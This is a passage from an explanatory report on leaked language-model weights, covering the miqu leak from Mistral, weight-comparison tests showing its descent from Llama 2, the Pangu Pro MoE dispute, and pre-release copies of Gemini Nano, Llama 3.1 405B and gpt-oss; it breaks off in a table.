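Miqu's answers also resembled Mistral Medium's, although users thought it did worse on harder tasks. This resemblance was the most direct evidence pointing to Mistral, but it did not prove a leak. Mistral Medium had been available for seven weeks, long enough for someone to collect its answers and fine-tune Llama 2 on them, much as the Stanford team had made Alpaca.

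### Rival explanations

Users argued about miqu's origin on the weekend of the upload. AINews' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a digest of discussions on the chat service Discord, described miqu as a possible leak or distillation of Mistral Medium, "not proven either way". Others thought it was a fine-tuned Llama 2. Both explanations could be true, because a model leaked from Mistral could have started as Llama 2.

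If a hobbyist had made the model by distillation, that would explain the style of its answers, but not why miqudev uploaded only quantized files. Someone who had trained the model would normally have had the 16-bit weights and little reason to withhold them. Training on texts of up to 32,768 tokens would also have cost considerably more than training Alpaca. Neither argument is decisive, but together they made a leak the better explanation even before Mistral commented.

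Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. Both VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* connected this theory with Mistral's habit of releasing models through unexplained torrent links. But Mistral had posted the Mixtral link from its own account and then published a description and an open licence. An anonymous upload without a licence would have brought Mistral some publicity but left businesses unsure whether they could use the model.

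### Test scores

Early scores were high for a model that people could run at home. AINews reported scores of 83.5 and 84.5 on EQ-Bench, in which a model reads a dialogue and estimates how strongly a character feels various emotions. VentureBeat described this as close to GPT-4's result. According to The Decoder, miqu equalled or beat Mixtral on most of the tests users ran, and beat Mistral Medium on some.

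| Test | Score | Source | File tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | 83.5 and 84.5 | AINews | Not stated |
| MMLU | 74 | AINews | Not stated |
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | 74.0% | 152334H | 16-bit copy of the five-bit file |
| MMLU, five examples | 75.5% | Hugging Face's leaderboard | Same copy |
| GSM8K, five examples | 70.4% | 152334H | Same copy |
| GSM8K, five examples | 67.7% | Hugging Face's leaderboard | Same copy |

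Llama 2 70B scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU with five examples, according to Meta's paper, so miqu's 75.5 is a substantial improvement. The scores also agree with one user's findings of 31 January, quoted by Second State, that miqu came just behind Mistral Medium on MT-bench, a test of conversation, and solved about 61 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval.

These results do not show that miqu equalled GPT-4. EQ-Bench tests one narrow ability, and on a harder set of tests that Hugging Face introduced later, the 16-bit copy solved 10.8 per cent of the most difficult mathematics problems. Second State gave the two-bit version a trick question about how many apples someone has today after eating three last week. Miqu answered correctly and Mistral 7B did not, but one question is too few to compare the models.

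The two GSM8K scores differ by 2.7 percentage points, or about 36 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the standard test set, although both tests used the same weights and five worked examples. Differences in the software or in how it extracts the final answer could account for the gap. 152334H's MMLU table also gives a standard error of 11.9 percentage points, which 152334H could not explain. The sampling error for a test of about 14,000 questions should be about 0.4 points.

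Quantization adds another uncertainty, because nobody outside Mistral and its customers could compare the files with the original. The loss is clear at low precision. On the same Wikipedia sample, the two-bit file had a perplexity of 4.65, while a three-bit version that a user made from the five-bit file had 4.30. Five-bit files usually lose much less, so the original model would probably have scored only slightly better than the table shows. The 16-bit copy has the same loss as the five-bit file, although Labonne called it an "unquantized version".

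Conversion itself can also damage a model. 152334H wrote that an earlier conversion had arranged the weights incorrectly. The likely reason is that llama.cpp and Hugging Face's software pair up the numbers in queries and keys differently before rotating them, so a converter has to reorder the rows of the query and key matrices. If it does this incorrectly, the matrices still have the right shapes and the program loads them without an error, but the model gives worse answers.

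### Mensch's confirmation

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak in a post on X on 31 January and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". At least one customer therefore had a copy, so the files could have left Mistral without a breach. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, or say how Mistral had identified them. The employee may have been miqudev or may have given the files to someone else.

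Mensch described the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)". The uploaded files were quantised, but his description doesn't identify who quantised them. Mistral may have supplied all three versions to customers, or the employee may have made some of them from a more precise file. Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so more than one outside organisation probably had it.

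Outsiders could not check the watermark. A developer can watermark a model by slightly changing many weights in a secret pattern. Quantization erases most of these changes if they are much smaller than the rounding step. With a step of 0.002, a change of 0.0001 would alter the stored whole number for only about one weight in twenty. The developer could still find the pattern by examining millions of weights, or could add the mark after quantization instead. A developer can also watermark a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt.

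Mensch did not say which method Mistral had used or whether each customer's copy had a different mark. If the marks differed, Mistral may have been able to identify the customer responsible, but a shared mark could show only that the model came from Mistral. 152334H's conversion kept the values of the quantized weights, so it would have preserved any mark in them, though further training or merging might have weakened the mark.

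Mensch called miqu an old model that Mistral had "retrained" from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. He was describing how Mistral originally made miqu, but Second State took him to mean that Mistral had retrained the model after the leak. Because Mensch also called this training "pretraining", it was probably continued pretraining on a large body of general text, followed by fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions. Mensch did not give the size of the Llama 2 model, but miqu's architecture matches only the 70B version.

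According to the post, Mistral began the training "the minute we got access to our entire cluster" and finished the pretraining on the day it released Mistral 7B. Meta had released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and Mistral 7B came out on 27 September, so the continued pretraining took at most 71 days, unless Mistral had obtained Llama 2 early. It probably took less, since Mistral had to wait for its cluster.

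### What remained unknown

Mensch did not disclose the number of tokens or the size of the cluster, or describe the data, and ten weeks alone is not enough to work out how much text Mistral used. To match Meta's 2 trillion tokens in 71 days, Mistral would have needed about 1,010 of the processors Meta used, running continuously. With 100 of them, it could have trained on about 200 billion tokens, and with 100 newer ones, considerably more.

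Mensch also never mentioned Mistral Medium. AINews reported that Mistral had confirmed miqu was "an early Mistral-medium checkpoint" and that its chief executive had confirmed the test results, but Mensch's post supports neither claim. Miqu's pretraining ended 75 days before Mistral Medium launched, which left Mistral time to improve the same model or train a different one on similar data.

The similar answers, equal text length and close scores make it plausible that miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium. But two models with the same fine-tuning data could also answer alike, even if their pretraining differed. If Mistral Medium was developed directly from miqu, it would also descend from Llama 2 and come under Meta's licence. Outsiders don't have Mistral Medium's weights, so they cannot compare the two models directly.

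Mensch ended by writing that Mistral had made good progress since and telling people to "stay tuned". VentureBeat and The Decoder took this as a hint that a model as good as GPT-4 was coming. It may have been a hint, but it was also a convenient way to turn attention from an embarrassing leak to the company's next product.

### Attribution instead of a takedown

Mensch responded on Hugging Face with "Might consider attribution", the title of a proposed change to miqu's description. News reports treated the phrase as a joking comment. The change came from the account arthurmensch and expanded the description from 491 bytes to 8.53 kB, and miqudev accepted it.

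A later version of the description, *miqu 70b*, begins with "Leaked from" above a large picture made of block characters. The picture takes up roughly 8 kB, so Mensch's edit probably added it. It is less certain that Mensch also wrote the words above it.

In a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked Hugging Face to remove the model out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open-source AI. Others responded by threatening to upload it again or share it as a torrent. Another said Mistral did not seem to mind and asked Hugging Face to contact the company before doing anything. A different user argued that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first LLaMA, but this is an exaggeration, because Meta had been discussing an open release before that leak.

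Mistral made no public demand for a takedown, whereas Meta had sent takedown notices over LLaMA. On 4 February, four days after Mensch's post, miqudev was still accepting edits, including one that added modster's video. About a year after the upload, all three files were still on miqudev's page.

Mensch did not explain the decision. A takedown would have achieved little after people had copied the files, and the model was old and already in the hands of several customers. A copyright claim would also have been awkward, because Mistral had started with Meta's weights and the law on copyright in weights was unsettled. Perhaps Mistral preferred to keep the goodwill of the people testing its model.

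Mistral's restraint did not give anyone permission to use the model. Several users asked miqudev for a licence, and one pointed out that nobody could legally use a proprietary model without one. Another asked Mensch to release this version openly, arguing that volunteers could fine-tune models but could not afford to pretrain competitive ones. Mistral did not publish an open licence for miqu in response.

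### Models derived from miqu

Most people who wanted to modify miqu started with 152334H's 16-bit copy. Hugging Face eventually listed 25 fine-tunes, 50 merges, 13 adapters (small sets of added weights) and 14 new quantizations of that copy.

Senku-70B, one of the fine-tunes, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, according to its developer. That is barely above the 84.5 that users had reported for miqu itself, so the test gives little reason to think the extra training helped. The developer uploaded the complete model, which the Vicuna group did not do at first, and separately published its differences from miqu, giving up all rights to them.

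Midnight Miqu combined miqu with Midnight Rose, a storytelling model descended from Llama 2. It became popular for fiction and role-play. Tensor ML was still hosting a four-bit copy of version 1.5 that it had updated in September 2024.

Other users made miqu larger without training it. The user wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* stacks three overlapping sections of the model's 80 layers (the first 40, the middle 40 and the last 40) to make 120. At 855,654,400 weights per layer, plus the vocabulary matrices, the total is 103.2 billion weights.

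Such a model can still produce sensible text despite its repeated layers, because each layer adds to the list of numbers it receives instead of replacing it. But it contains no trained weights that miqu lacked and takes about 50 per cent more computing to run. wolfram also used the same method to make a version with 120 billion weights.

*miquliz 120b GGUF* alternates groups of about 15 layers from miqu with groups from lzlv, another descendant of Llama 2 70B. Like merging by averaging, this normally works only when the two models share a parent, so coherent output would be some further evidence that miqu shares Llama 2's ancestry.

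The legal status of all these models was unclear. 152334H had added a "NOMERGE" licence to the 16-bit copy, a standard open-source text with an added ban on merging the copy's weights with others. Users mocked the idea that someone who had converted a leaked file could set terms for it, and the 50 merges suggest that few took the ban seriously. Senku's developer could give up rights only to the changes, not to the underlying weights.

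wolfram took the opposite view, writing that machine-made weights have no copyright owner and that nobody could therefore restrict their use. That is a possible reading of the law, but no court had confirmed it. The same page jokingly warned that nobody should use the model because it contained leaked weights, and recommended Mistral's official models instead. For a business the warning was sensible advice, since Mistral had never licensed miqu to the public and Meta's licence covered the Llama 2 weights from which Mistral had made it.

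## Testing whether miqu descends from Llama 2

When Arthur Mensch said that Mistral had made miqu from Llama 2, the main public evidence was his statement and the shapes of miqu's weight matrices. In February 2025, Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed, Rohith Kuditipudi and Percy Liang of Stanford University published a test that compares the weights directly. They developed it on smaller models with known histories and then applied it to miqu.

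### Why identical shapes are not enough

Miqu's matrix shapes could not show whether it descends from Llama 2, because anyone with enough computing power can train a new model with Llama 2's published layout. OpenLLaMA and Amber, for example, have the layout of Meta's smallest Llama model, but outside groups trained them from scratch.

Comparing what two models write is no more reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models differ in the probabilities they assign to the next token. Code Llama, which Meta developed from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the first LLaMA did, even though Meta trained the first LLaMA separately. The users who judged miqu by the style of its answers in January 2024 relied on this kind of evidence.

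### How the test works

The test's null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are independent, meaning that their training started from separate random initializations. Two such models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's answers.

The test relies on the order of the units in each feed-forward part. The random starting values set this order, and further training preserves it. For each layer, the program takes the "up" matrix, one of the two feed-forward matrices that expand each token's list of numbers. In a model of Llama 2 70B's size, this matrix has 28,672 rows, one per unit, with 8,192 numbers in each. The program compares every row in one model with every row in the other, about 822 million comparisons per layer. It scores each pair by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the rows' entry-by-entry products divided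 by the product of their vector lengths. The score is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated rows. The program then pairs the two models' units one to one to maximize the total similarity.

Next it checks whether the pairing keeps the original order. Suppose a layer has only five units. If unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, the order is 1 2 3 4 5. Five units have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. For independent models, all of them are equally likely, so the original order would appear by chance one time in 120.

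The test uses Spearman's rank correlation rather than requiring a perfect order, because further training may change a few units so much that they pair wrongly. The correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where d is the number of places a unit has moved and h is the number of units.

| Order of the partners | Sum of d² | Correlation | Chance of doing at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 in 120 |
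| 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 5 in 120 |
| 2 1 4 3 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 8 in 120 |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | 40 | −1.0 | 120 in 120 |

The last column is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true. The possible orders of 28,672 units are too many to list (their number has more than 115,000 digits), so the program converts the correlation r into t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and gets the p-value from the t distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. This approximation is poor for five units but very good for thousands. With 28,672 units, chance correlations are typically about 0.006 either side of zero, so a correlation of 0.03 would have a p-value of less than one in a million.

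Finally, the program combines the layers' p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all 80 layers and compares the total with the value expected from independent models. If every layer gave a p-value of 0.1, which is unremarkable for a single layer, the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The p-value is valid only if training treats all units alike, whatever their position. The usual training methods meet this condition, but a method that set each unit's learning rate according to its number would violate it. Only one of the two models has to meet the condition, so if Meta trained Llama 2 in the usual way, the risk of a false match is known whatever Mistral or miqudev did to miqu.

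### The result for miqu

The main trial used models with the same architecture as the smallest Llamas. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to represent, while the p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models. The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2. Its additional training used over a third as many tokens as Llama 2's own training.

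Zhu and colleagues also checked that similar training alone does not produce a match. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the texts. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and the p-values stayed between 0.64 and 0.82.

They then compared Llama 2 70B with three other models of the same size.

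| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | p-value |
|---|---|
| miqu | about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | 0.539 |

The p-value reported for miqu is the smallest number that the standard 64-bit format can hold at full precision, so the true value may be far lower. Llama 3.1 70B is a useful control because it comes from the same company as Llama 2 and has up matrices of the same shape. It shows no sign of shared weights, and neither does Palmyra-Fin, a finance model from the American company Writer.

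Chance therefore does not credibly explain the match between miqu and Llama 2 70B, so miqu was not trained from new random weights. The release dates leave little doubt that Llama 2 came first. The test does not show whether miqu came from the base model or the chat model, because both descend from the same random initial weights.

The result also doesn't show what Mistral added, including the training data and the number of tokens. Nor can the test detect whether miqu learned from another model's answers, so it cannot rule out one of the rival explanations from January 2024, that a hobbyist had fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on answers from Mistral Medium. Such a model would have produced the same match. The test supports Mensch's account of miqu's parent, but the evidence that the files came from Mistral is still his admission.

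### Rounding errors and deliberate reordering

Miqu leaked only in quantized form, so the copy that Zhu and colleagues tested, miqu-1-70b-pytorch, presumably came from one of miqudev's files. They did not study the effect of quantization separately. Quantization could have made a real match harder to detect, but it could hardly have created a false one, because it rounds each weight in place, independently of Llama 2.

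A rough calculation suggests that rounding the weights had little effect on the comparison. With five bits per weight, a typical rounding error is about 4 per cent of the size of a typical weight, which lowers the cosine similarity between a row and its original from 1 to about 0.999. Even with two bits, the similarity should stay above 0.9. If the rows of unrelated models pointed in random directions, the best match among 28,672 candidates would have a similarity of only about 0.05. Rounding and further training can therefore change the weights a lot before a unit pairs with the wrong partner.

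Converting the file from llama.cpp's format should not have affected the result either, because the conversion reorders only the query and key matrices, and the test uses the up matrices.

Deliberate reordering is a much more serious problem, since it defeats the order test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues disguised the small Llama 2 by rotating the lists of numbers that pass between its layers and adjusting the matrices to compensate. The order test then gave a p-value of 0.517 when comparing Llama 2 with the disguised copy. A high p-value, such as Palmyra-Fin's, is therefore consistent with independence but doesn't prove it. The test worked on miqu, so nobody had effectively disguised it in this way.

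Their second test avoids the problem by comparing two pairings of the models' units. Each unit has a row in the up matrix and another in the "gate" matrix, which controls how much of the unit's result passes on. The model multiplies the two results, so anyone who moves a unit's row in one matrix has to move its row in the other to match. The program runs text through both models, pairs their units once by gate results and again by up results, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both pairings are out of order in the same way, whereas the pairings for unrelated models disagree at random.

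This gate test detected the disguised copy immediately. It also worked against an attack that required more computation, in which Zhu and colleagues replaced one feed-forward part at a time in a descendant of Llama 2 with a new one, twice as wide and trained from scratch to imitate it. The weakest result, for the 31st of 32 layers, was still about 10⁻²⁶. These values are not true probabilities of error, because no proof covers every possible disguise. On the 141 unrelated pairs, however, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be.

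The gate test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so it can also reveal how a developer made a model. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B. The test matched all 28 layers of the smaller model to layers of the larger one and showed that Meta had dropped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29.

### Later ways of comparing weights

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) compares models using the matrix that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The matrix's columns, or channels, are in an arbitrary order set by the model's random initialization. The method takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and finds the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. For related models, this rotation is close to one that leaves every channel in place, or one that simply reorders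 the channels if someone has shuffled them.

The trace, T, measures how close the rotation comes to a pure reordering. For n channels, it can be at most n. For unrelated models and any one order chosen beforehand, it is usually between −2 and 2. The program searches all n! possible orders for the best one, so the estimated p-value is n! × exp(−T²/2). In one experiment with 896 channels, T was 325.9. The exponential is then about 10⁻²³⁰⁶³ and 896! is about 10²²⁵⁸, so the p-value is roughly 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁵.

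That experiment tested whether a new vocabulary would hide a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein erased the token matrix of a small Qwen model from Alibaba, gave the model a different vocabulary and retrained it. After 1.6 billion tokens, the method detected nothing. After 3.3 billion, it matched 828 of the 896 channels correctly, and after 4.8 billion, all of them. The rest of the network still had the old arrangement of channels, so the new token matrix had to learn to fit it.

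The method classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for detecting derived models. It also tolerates far more noise than quantization normally adds. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the token matrix of Llama 3.2 3B, the trace stayed above 99 per cent of its maximum, while the model's MMLU score fell from 54 per cent to 26, about what guessing would give. The method can't reconstruct a family tree, because it can't tell which two of three related models are closest. Some combinations of changes made to disguise a model may also go undetected.

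*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a model to only eight numbers. The method uses singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches different directions. It calculates how evenly the largest singular values of each layer's gate matrix are spread, then averages the results within each of eight groups of layers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists of eight numbers.

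In a first set of 29 pairs, directly related models scored at least 0.97 and unrelated ones at most 0.23. In a larger set of 120 pairs, the two groups' scores overlapped. A related pair outscored an unrelated one 98.7 per cent of the time, but a threshold of 0.9 missed 3 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. A false-positive rate of 4 per cent is too high for searching thousands of public models and would produce far more false accusations than the order test.

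Quantized copies scored close to that threshold. A four-bit copy of a Qwen model scored 0.926 against the original, and an eight-bit copy scored 0.911. The lower eight-bit score is odd, because eight bits preserve the weights more accurately, and He and colleagues do not explain it. They also showed that someone could deliberately lower the score. Small changes aimed at the strongest directions reduced it to 0.891 while raising the model's perplexity by only 3 per cent.

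Chen and colleagues measure how much a descendant has changed, which the order test does not show. They compare the 256 strongest directions of each matrix in the parent and the descendant, and measure how far the worst-aligned ones have turned. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of the Alpaca examples, the alignment score was 0.976, and with all the examples it fell to 0.889. Meta's own instruction-following version scored 0.814. Older methods gave scores of nearly 1 in every case.

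The score depends on the method of training as well as the amount, so it is not a reliable measure of the amount. Alibaba's instruction-following version of Qwen3 4B scored only 0.208 against its base model. Estimating how much text Mistral used for miqu would require training several copies of Llama 2 70B on known amounts of similar data and comparing their scores with miqu's. Even then, miqu's unknown fine-tuning would make the estimate less certain.

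### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Miqu's origin is unusually easy to test because the model has the same layout as Llama 2, nobody had effectively disguised it, and Mistral had admitted where it came from. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE lacked those advantages, and its origin was disputed. Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025 and said it had trained it from scratch. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B.

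Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral, with several alternative feed-forward parts in each layer, whereas Qwen2.5 14B has one per layer. A developer can turn a model like Qwen2.5 14B into a mixture-of-experts model by "upcycling", which means building the alternative parts from the original feed-forward part and training the result further. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleges that Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5 14B this way. Upcycling changes the feed-forward parts most, so the paper's main comparison uses the attention matrices.

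They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query matrix, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They did the same for the key, value and output matrices, then correlated Pangu's four curves with Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

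The method has some support from known cases. Alibaba openly upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE from a smaller model, and its curves still resemble its parent's. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on LeaFBench, the method classified 99.6 per cent of pairs correctly. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore a reasonable warning sign.

But it is much weaker evidence than the match between miqu and Llama 2. The order test uses the positions of 28,672 units in each of 80 layers, and a developer would be very unlikely to reproduce an arbitrary order by accident. Yoon's curves contain only a few dozen numbers each, and their shape may depend on the training recipe as well as the starting weights. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 among Qwen models, some of which differ in size and probably started from separate random weights. They calculated p-values, but an ordinary p-value tests whether a correlation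 is zero, which is the wrong comparison when unrelated models commonly reach 0.3 to 0.7.

Chen and colleagues later found that this method could not cleanly separate unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series. They reported better results with their own measure, which uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights. The two measures are closely related, because this value is the standard deviation times a constant if the weights average zero. The improvement probably comes mostly from including the feed-forward matrices. Their criticism does not clear Huawei, because the older method still gave high scores to models that shared a base.

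Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also called it the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Training on Ascend chips would not rule out copying, since Huawei could have loaded Qwen's weights onto them and continued training.

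The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as Zhang (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code and followed the relevant standards, according to *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025), an article for the business news service Yicai. This plausibly explains the copyright line. A company can reuse another's code for running a model and still train its own weights, so the line is weak evidence of where the weights came from.

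A former Huawei employee also claimed that Pangu had reused parts of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news. An insider could know things that the weights cannot show, but such a claim needs supporting documents. It was also hard to assess the accusing paper's author, who was unnamed and, according to TMTPost, claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available. Neither the anonymity nor the deletion affects the calculation, which anyone can repeat because both companies published their weights.

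Some differences between the models are also weaker evidence for Huawei than they seem. Pangu has a different vocabulary from Qwen, but the experiment with the small Qwen model shows that a developer can replace the vocabulary without erasing evidence of the model's origin. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, which would have greatly changed any inherited weights but might not have removed every trace of them.

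In February 2026 Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin. Descent from Qwen is plausible, but the published correlations don't establish it. Huawei could provide much better evidence by releasing checkpoints from the start of training. If it trained the model from scratch, the earliest checkpoints should have nearly random weights, whereas a model built from Qwen would resemble Qwen most at the beginning.

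## Copies that appeared just before release or were extracted from devices, 2024 and 2025

In the summer of 2024, outsiders began sharing weights that developers were already sending to users or were about to publish. They shared the weights of Gemini Nano, a small model that Google had delivered to people's computers through Chrome, and those of Llama 3.1 405B, a day before Meta released it. A year later, the files of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared briefly on Hugging Face four days before their release.

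### Gemini Nano

Gemini Nano is a small model in Google's Gemini family that runs on users' devices, while Google keeps the large Gemini models on its own servers. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* explains that Google does this because on-device models work offline and cost nothing per request, which suits frequent small tasks such as summarising and proofreading.

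Google cannot have these advantages and also keep the weights to itself. The device uses the weights to compute each answer, so they must be in its memory while the model runs. A developer can compress or encrypt the file, but software on the same device must be able to reverse this, and the device belongs to the user. Protected hardware can make the weights harder to read, but a browser also has to work on computers without it.

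According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, Chrome downloads Nano in the background. A download interrupted by closing the browser resumes if the user reopens Chrome within 30 days. Chrome also checks for a newer version of the model each time it starts.

Some features, such as proofreading, need a small set of additional weights, which Chrome downloads along with the model. These weights use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores the change to a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones. For a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, two matrices of 2,000 × 8 and 8 × 2,000 hold 32,000 numbers in total instead of 4 million.

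Around June 2024, the user oongaboongahacker posted a 1.78 GB weights file on Hugging Face under the title *Gemini-Nano*. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, an uploader's description, traces the file to Canary, the test version of Chrome. The uploader thought the file was in TFLite, a Google format for models on phones and other small devices, and gave instructions for running it with MediaPipe, a toolkit Google had already published. Outsiders could therefore use the model without reconstructing its architecture.

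In July 2024, Xenova posted to *gemini-nano* a vocabulary and short configuration files for Hugging Face's software, a step towards running Gemini Nano without Google's tools. The vocabulary file is 17.5 MB, which suggests it holds far more tokens than LLaMA's 32,000. The main configuration file is only 208 bytes, too small to describe the architecture in as much detail as Llama 2 70B's does.

The 1.78 GB weights file would hold about 3.6 billion weights at four bits each, or about 1.8 billion at eight bits. To determine how many weights the model has, someone has to check the number format of each matrix in the file.

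PromptLayer's *gemini-nano* describes an extracted copy as a base model with some instruction tuning. Google's documentation also uses the term "base model", but for the model to which Chrome applies the LoRA weights. The two accounts are consistent if Google gave one general model a little instruction training and then specialised it for particular features. In that case, someone with only the main file would probably get worse proofreading than Chrome's users do.

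It is unclear whether Google asked anyone to remove the copies. oongaboongahacker's copy was still on Hugging Face nine months after the upload. Google has since given developers direct access to LiteRT-LM, the software that runs Nano in its own products.

In May 2026, users complained that Chrome had put a file containing Nano's weights on their computers without a clear explanation. A Verge article, reposted in beSpacific's *Chrome’s AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026), gave the file's size as 4 GB, more than twice that of the 2024 copy. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) identified the file as Gemini Nano and reported that Google was adding a setting to delete it.

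### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights, on 23 July 2024. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, published that day, reported that this version had "allegedly" leaked on Hugging Face the day before and could be downloaded through 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* dates the first report to the early morning of 23 July. The two dates agree if NewBeeNLP was using Chinese time.

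According to NewBeeNLP, the Hugging Face page soon disappeared, and its owner had apparently failed to make it private in time. If so, the leak was an accident by someone with early access, at Meta or a company helping with the launch.

Both accounts are secondhand, and the best evidence that the file was genuine is its size, which NewBeeNLP gives as 763.84 GB. If that figure is in binary gigabytes (GiB) of 1,073,741,824 bytes, which many programs use, the file was 820.2 billion bytes. At two bytes per weight, that is enough for 410.1 billion weights, about 1 per cent more than the expected 405 billion. If the figure is in decimal gigabytes, the file was too small, because 405 billion weights need 810 GB.

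Duplicated key-value heads can explain the excess. According to the architecture Meta published with the release, the model has 405.85 billion weights, 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. Storing every key-value head twice would add 126 × 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 weights, or 4.23 billion, for a total of 410.08 billion. At two bytes each, they would take up 763.84 GiB, exactly the reported figure. Engineers sometimes duplicate key-value heads when they spread a model over more processors than there are heads, so that each processor has its own copy.

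As with LLaMA, a matching size does not prove the contents are genuine, but anyone faking the leak would have needed to know the architecture before Meta published it. From 23 July, people who had kept the copy could compare it with Meta's official files, as Matthew Di Ferrante had done with LLaMA.

Test scores that circulated at the same time put the model ahead of GPT-4o on some tasks and behind it on others, according to NewBeeNLP. Producing such scores requires running the model, which few people could have done. At 16 bits per weight, it needs at least eleven processors with 80 GB of memory each, and a typical server has eight. The scores therefore probably came from tests by Meta or one of its partners.

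For the official release, Meta quantized the model from 16 bits to 8 so that it would run on a single server, according to a Meta passage quoted by Willison. The weights then take up about 406 GB, and a server with eight such processors has 640 GB of memory.

The release also included training details that the leaked file could not have shown. *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*, a repost of Meta's announcement, reports that the model was trained on over 15 trillion tokens using more than 16,000 H100 processors. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 44 times as many as for Llama 2 70B.

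It is unclear whether Meta responded to the leak. Takedown notices like those it had sent over LLaMA would have achieved little, because Meta was about to release the file for free.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 1 August 2025, people were sharing screenshots of Hugging Face pages named gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under two accounts whose names began with "yofo". TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*, a repost of an article by Ryan Daws, reports that the accounts had members from OpenAI. Someone had already deleted the pages, but a configuration file had leaked.

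Programmers discussed the find on the forum Hacker News, in a thread reproduced on frontpage. Some joked that the accident was deliberate, and others thought incompetence explained it just as well. The accounts had members from OpenAI, so employees preparing the release seem the most likely source, but it is unclear whether they meant the public to see the pages. One commenter asked where to download the model, which was no longer on Hugging Face. Another, 152334H, presumably the person who had converted miqu to 16 bits, was already planning to run it on two 48 GB graphics cards.

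The configuration file described a mixture-of-experts model, like Mixtral. Each layer of such a model contains several feed-forward networks, called experts. For every token, a small matrix called the router scores the experts in each layer, and the model runs only the highest-scoring ones and adds their outputs, weighted by score.

In gpt-oss, the router picks four experts. If their scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the model uses the exponential function to convert them into shares of 53, 20, 20 and 7 per cent.

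OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the weights on 5 August, lets readers check people's earlier conclusions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), also quotes an article about the leak that gave the number of layers.

| Detail | Before the release | Where | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the larger model | About 120 billion | TAO Daily | 116.83 billion |
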